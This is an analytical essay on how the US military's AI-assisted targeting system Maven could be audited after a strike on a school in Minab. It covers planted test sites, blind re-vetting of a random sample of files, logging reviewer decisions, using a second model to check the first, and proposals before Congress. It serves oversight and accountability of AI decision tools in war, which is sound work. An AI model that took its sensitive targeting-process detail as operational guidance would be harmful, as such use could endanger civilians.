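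The Intercept reports that the Pentagon brought in AI assessments as it cut its civilian protection staff. If such a tool reads only the military's own imagery and records, it will tend to repeat their errors, no matter how many reports it can process.

### The Minab inquiry

The strike on the Minab school rested on an outdated record. Cohen's sources said the strike went through the first two phases of battle damage assessment within a week. Those phases indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third phase, which the sources said almost always follows a noteworthy strike, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

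The Pentagon had announced a separate investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command had held it since. Cohen's sources said the command let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators.

A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace phase 3 and could not run alongside it, because the case needed a body independent of the agencies involved in the strike. The official said the report was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps.

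The argument for independence has some force, because the DIA runs the database that held the wrong record and would have been examining its own work. But an investigation into fault and an intelligence review have different uses, and one source said both could have happened at once. An investigator needs time to establish who did what in 2016 or 2019. A commander who is still choosing targets needs to know within days which other records might have the same defect. US forces were still striking Iran while the interviews were withheld.

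One of the sources suspected that senior leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command had another motive, which was to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year the DIA carried out a phase 3 assessment of the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request, and concluded that they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to what President Trump had said. The result reached the press, and the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. This is one anonymous person's account, and the timing fits the official explanation as well. Even so, analysts who saw what followed the 2025 assessment have an obvious reason to wait for an order next time.

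About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, demanding an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence. Trump told Fox News in July that he would have to speak to the generals about releasing the findings, and added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". The Pentagon had still not published a report by late November, nine months after the strike. It has changed Maven in the meantime, but outsiders cannot tell whether the changes match what the general found.

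## How the process could be audited

An audit examines the whole process, including strikes nobody has complained about, to find out how often it goes wrong and at which step, whereas an investigation traces the causes of one strike that went wrong. The US military has published no such audit for Maven. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not so much who decides, a person or a machine, as whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. Without that check, Lewis argued, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

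Most ways of checking need little new technology. They need records, analysts' time, and someone with permission to see the files.

### Where a nomination came from

The audit that takes the least work is a query across all the target files. For each nomination, the command would have to keep the name of the person or program that proposed it, the software version, any score and the cut-off in force at the time. It would also need the source of every fact in the file and the dates when somebody observed, entered and last reviewed that fact.

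Commands could easily confuse the date of a target's latest review with the date of its military label. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school in Minab "continued to be revalidated" as a target after an analyst had raised concerns. A file that showed only the latest review would have looked current, although the military label dated from before the school had its own fence.

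The average age of a file's sources can also mislead. If a file on a building contains a photograph from last week, a radar return and an intercepted call from yesterday, and a database entry from 13 years ago, its sources are on average about three years old. The useful number is the age of the newest source on how people use the building. Here, that source is the database entry, so the number is 13 years. A program could calculate this number for every file and list the files with the highest first.

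This audit covers only what went into a file. It would have exposed the old label in Minab but not the analyst's 2019 note, which was in an unlinked tool.

It is hard to keep records of how the software reached its result. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". Engineers can write down the logic of a fixed ranking rule but not that of a neural network, at least not in a form that a reviewer could use. If an officer asks a language model why it listed a site, the answer is a plausible explanation, not a record of the computation. Keeping the exact inputs and a copy of the model is more useful, because an auditor can then delete one source, run the model again and see whether the site is still on the list. Engineers have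 changed Maven dozens of times since February and the Pentagon has been replacing Claude, so nobody can rerun the first day's list without the old versions.

### Known schools and hospitals as tests

Auditors can also add sites whose use they already know to the stream of nominations and see which checks catch them. A planted school tests different checks depending on how they disguise it. If it has the correct code, the comparison with the no-strike list should catch it at once, but this shows only that the software can compare two lists. If the auditors delete its no-strike entry, an analyst has to spot the school in an image. If they also give it an old military label, somebody has to doubt the record, which nobody did effectively in Minab.

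A small number of tests cannot rule out a high miss rate. If staff catch all 20 schools planted as tests, they could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of such cases, because a team with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20.

Putting a real school's coordinates into a live targeting system is dangerous, so auditors should work in a copy of the system or have a lock that stops anyone assigning a weapon to the planted file. A copy is safer but less realistic, since staff who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than they do at the end of a 12-hour shift. Somebody has also already identified the planted places correctly, whereas a clinic that opened last month in a private house is harder to find. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be higher than the command's catch rate in real operations.

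### Public registers and maps

School registers, lists of health facilities and ordinary maps come from people with no part in the targeting process, so their mistakes mostly differ from those made in that process. Looking up a target on a service such as Google Maps can reveal to the provider where the military is looking. A command can avoid this by downloading the data for a whole country and checking targets against it on its own classified network.

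An auditor can test the no-strike list without any target by checking it against a country's own records, such as its register of schools. If 30 of 300 schools drawn at random from the register have no entry on the list, then roughly 10 per cent of registered schools are missing, and the true share is probably between 7 and 14 per cent. Staff could do this in peacetime for every country they have plans for. They would then know where finding no conflict with the list is only weak evidence that a target is not protected.

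Registers list schools that have closed or that troops have occupied, and they omit shelters that opened recently. Two maps may agree only because both copied the same old government list. An enemy could label a barracks as a school on a map that anyone can edit. If a file matches a register entry, a person should therefore review it before the target is removed, and a file with no match still needs the ordinary checks.

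### Vetting a random sample again

To estimate how many approved targets are wrong, auditors can draw their files at random and have a second team identify each site from scratch. The second team must not see the original labels and shouldn't know which sites the command approved. Auditors should therefore mix in ordinary buildings of similar size and age, because otherwise the team could safely guess that every site is military.

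Suppose the team finds no errors in *n* files. If a share *p* of all approved files is wrong, the probability of drawing *n* correct ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants the largest *p* for which such a clean sample would not be surprising, and by convention a result is surprising if it has less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

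p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 files finds no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the error rate is about 1 per cent. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would be free of errors.

Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If each strike had one file, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 135 wrong targets. An audit of 300 files could find no errors and still be consistent with 135 strikes on places like the school in Minab. If the audit did find errors, the possible number of wrong targets would rise quickly.

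| Wrong files in a sample of 300 | Best estimate for 13,500 strikes | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 135 |
| 1 | 45 | 213 |
| 3 | 135 | 349 |

Larger samples lower the upper limit on wrong strikes, but slowly. If auditors check 3,000 files and find no errors, the limit falls to about a dozen. Auditors would have to open 12,825 of the 13,500 files, or 95 per cent, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong file if there were only one. If a careful re-vetting takes four hours per file, an invented but plausible figure, 300 files would take ten analysts ten 12-hour days, and 3,000 files would take a hundred analysts the same time.

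These limits assume that the second team always recognises a wrong target. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles, and a clean sample of 300 is consistent with as many as 270 wrong strikes. If the team relies on the same target database as everyone else, it will miss almost all the errors that come from the database, and the calculated limit will be low even if there are many of them. Planted tests measure what share of wrong targets the team catches. A team that wrongly calls 5 per cent of lawful targets civilian would flag about 15 of 300 correct files, so someone has to settle the disagreements with better evidence before multiplying them by 45 to estimate the total number of wrong strikes.

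Random sampling can estimate how often a targeting process makes errors, but it is a poor way to protect a particular building. If auditors had randomly drawn 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, the chance of including the Minab school would have been only 30 per cent. To prevent errors, staff should check the riskiest files first. If 200 of the 1,000 files had relied on evidence more than five years old about how a site was used, a team could have checked all 200 in less time than the random 300. Those checks would not show how common errors were among the other 800, so a command needs both methods.

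### Comparing estimates with what happened

Years ago, Lewis and the Joint Staff called for comparing estimated civilian harm with actual harm. That comparison needs the original estimate for every strike, including estimates of zero, and a count of victims that doesn't depend on the targeting file. The count has to include people inside the target, because the estimation formula leaves them out when the record describes the building as purely military.

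Even with perfect counts, such a comparison can mislead, because strikes with high estimates often don't happen. Suppose a hundred proposed strikes would each kill ten civilians, and the estimates are right on average but come out at five, ten or fifteen equally often. If strikes estimated above ten don't go ahead, the approved strikes have an average estimate of 7.5 but kill ten civilians each. The auditor finds a third more deaths than staff estimated, even though the method has no bias. The gap still matters, because commanders are approving strikes that kill more people than they think. But the correction should be made to the figure the commander sees, since the weapon tables aren't at fault.

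The estimate of how many people are in a building is probably the weakest input, and staff can audit it without attacking anything. They could estimate the number of people in 100 randomly chosen houses, then watch the houses for a day and compare. In Gaza, this would have shown how often the formula based on phone data missed a house full of displaced relatives.

Isolating the effect of the AI is much harder. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the second. Deaths tripled, but strikes more than doubled, so deaths per strike rose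 by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. However, a change in the rules for strikes could alone explain the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there no longer needed near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.

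Auditors could separate the two causes if they could compare strikes with and without AI in the same months, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions without that information. In Iran, even a full list would not have been enough if Maven supported nearly every strike, because there would be too few strikes without AI to compare. A command could still test an individual function by having reviewers record their own answer on each file before the software shows its warnings. Every file would then produce a result with and without the tool, and reviewers would still see the warnings for every file.

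### What reviewers did with each file

Software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which sources they looked at, what they changed, and whether they rejected the target. It can also record who dismissed a warning and the reason they gave. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence on Iran. A log would show how many of these warnings there were, who dismissed them, and whether any concerned Minab.

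Logged review times and refusal rates are easy to misread. A file can stay open while nobody is reading it, and a five-minute minimum can lead reviewers to keep files open for five minutes without examining them more closely. A refusal rate near zero could mean that reviewers accept everything or that the nominations are good. The log is far more useful when auditors also have a random sample of files checked by people who don't know the original decisions. If reviewers correctly refused 10 wrong files out of 1,000, and the sample suggests that they approved another 20 wrong ones, then the review catches about a third of the errors.

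If the log shows that every reviewer opened the machine's recommendation before the images, that order would help explain a high rate of agreement with the machine. Reviewers may also write less candid notes if a commander will read them, so an office outside the chain of command should hold the log.

### Maven since Minab

The best public account of what changed after Minab is The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It says the military has added open-source data, given Maven functions for re-examining intelligence and flagging inconsistencies, and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. It gives no figures for how many errors the new functions catch or how often they raise false alarms.

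Tighter procedures are hard to judge from outside because the old ones also looked adequate. Völkerrechtsblog notes, citing The New York Times, that officers were already expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before a strike when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information on a target was outdated. Only a log of who consulted what would show whether staff follow the new procedures better than the old ones.

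Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself, and that it cannot correct the official database. This restriction is sensible because a program that could rewrite the database might spread its own mistakes to every tool that reads from it. But it leaves a gap between noticing an error and fixing it. Auditors can measure that gap by recording how many warnings staff confirmed, how many records someone then corrected, and how long each correction took. The 2019 note about Minab had been open for more than six years when the missiles hit. Kaine asked Hegseth to say by 14 August what formal procedures exist for analysts to report a concern about a target and for someone to review the target afterwards. It would be surprising if a working procedure existed and nobody had mentioned it in the five months between the strike and Kaine's letter.

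A checker that uses the same old records as the system it checks will mostly produce the same results. The new open-source data helps, but Maven now both proposes targets and checks them for faults, and Palantir builds both functions. A model from another company would be a better checker, though models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Auditors can measure how often two models miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 60 of 300 known errors. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 12 of them. If both miss 50, the second model catches only 10 of the errors the first missed and adds little to the check.

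I would still use AI for this work wherever the alternative is no check at all.

### Who could carry out an audit

The Pentagon's own testers work in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate committee's text would make that office responsible for showing that military AI works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The testers are well suited to running tests with planted schools and trials before a new version goes into use, but it is less clear that they would have access to a command's live files during a war.

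The Pentagon's inspector general has already used the department's own records to trace the decline of the civilian harm programme, so it could probably audit target files the same way. The Government Accountability Office is more independent of the Pentagon, but both bodies can only recommend changes, not order them. The GAO warned about the target database in 2020, and the database was still in use when the missiles hit Minab.

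Congress can demand answers, but so far it has mostly sent letters. In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon does not have to answer letters from the minority party. Congress can also impose requirements by law, and the 2026 defence act already requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. How much that helps depends on whether the framework tests only the model or the whole path from model to approved target.

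Allies may have more influence than they use. They supply intelligence and bases, and doing so gives them legal duties of their own. An ally could make access to logs a condition of its help, or check a shared target list against its own list of schools before a campaign. Allies usually don't because none wants to be the one that slows operations down.

Palantir has the best technical view of Maven and the strongest interest in a favorable result, so it could supply logs and old versions of the software for somebody else to judge. Reporters, Airwars and the UN mission have less stake in the result but also less access. They could establish what stood in Minab and what hit it, but they can study only the targets that were struck. They can't tell whether staff caught a hundred other schools that morning or none.

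### Secrecy, contracts and missing logs

Secrecy is the most commonly cited barrier to an audit, and it is partly justified. A target file can reveal an informant or which enemy sites the United States has found. But an auditor with a security clearance can read the file without publishing it, and a finding such as "we re-vetted 300 files and found three wrong" gives an enemy almost no useful information. The Pentagon also discloses information about targeting when it chooses to. In a June 2026 court filing, its chief AI officer swore that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that put "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

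Companies increasingly rent out software like Maven by subscription, and the supplier may control the logs and old versions that auditors need unless the contract provides otherwise. Contractors could also restrict or switch off a system that the military depends on. Tech Policy Press observes that the annual defence bill pushed back against renting missile defence this way but did not address the spread of subscriptions in surveillance and targeting.

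Auditors may also lack a rule to check AI target nomination against. The Pentagon issued the main US rule in this area, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It covers how people select and attack targets with autonomous weapons, and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. Maven gives an officer a ranked list of targets but does not fire weapons, so the directive, as written, probably does not cover it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that extending the directive to such systems would be a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

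### The proposals of 2026

Both chambers of Congress have proposed that change in their defence bills for 2027. The House text would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, and to address auditability and traceability. The Senate committee's text covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require staff to be trained in how to question and override the system, and would require records of target selection. Both bills would create a system for reporting AI incidents.

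Several senators had proposed stricter measures in separate bills, which Just Security compares. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require audit mechanisms for the riskiest uses. It would also require approval from senior defence officials and notice to Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Adam Schiff's would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence, which is close to the planted-school test.

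Under Elissa Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon could waive a ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment only if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. There is no public figure for how often trained people nominate the wrong target. To reliably tell a 4 per cent error rate from a 5 per cent one under the usual statistical conventions, auditors would also need about 6,700 cases for the machine and as many for the people.

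The Senate's repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but it could miss a case like Minab. As far as anyone has shown, nothing malfunctioned there. The software handled a wrong record as designed, so an engineer could honestly report no incident. Just Security finds that most of the proposals are better at detecting technical failures than at showing how those failures affect civilians, and that few require reports on civilian harm or on staff relying too much on the machine. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm or deals with reviews after a strike. Blind re-vetting and comparing estimates with outcomes, the audits that would reveal most about wrong targets, therefore remain optional.

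*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate had only a committee version. Negotiators from both chambers usually settle on a compromise that Congress votes on in December or January, so any of these provisions could still be dropped.

### Objections about speed and secrecy

Most of the military's objections to oversight come from people who have left the service. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, thinks that AI for target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worries that Congress will not loosen restrictions fast enough as the technology improves. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, that incident reporting would push the Pentagon to report on matters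 where it has made clear it does not want much oversight. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said that after 36 years in uniform he understood the instinct to say "leave us alone we know how to do this", but he now wants a law because he thinks a Pentagon policy is not enough. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agrees, but prefers a general framework that lets the department move quickly.

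The objection that controls slow operations is weaker against audits than against most other controls. Logging is automatic, a comparison with public maps takes minutes, and a second team can re-vet a random sample while the campaign continues. Only checks that hold back a strike until someone responds cause delays in battle, and a command can do most of those before a war it has planned. The pace itself also needs auditing. Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist any limit on pace or scale, and that none of the bills addresses either.

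Hudson proposes that, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military suspend the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals, and then publicly explain the system's role. This would slow operations. Software companies similarly stop releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

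After Minab, Central Command could have kept Maven running and held back only the fixed targets whose recorded use nobody had confirmed in, say, the past year. This would have avoided most of the problems with suspending the whole system. A commander could fairly argue that staff now see the battlefield through Maven, and that switching it off in the middle of a war could produce more mistakes. An enemy might also stage evidence of civilian deaths to get it suspended. According to Cohen's sources, evidence of outdated intelligence was emerging within a week, so the command knew by then which kind of record to pull.
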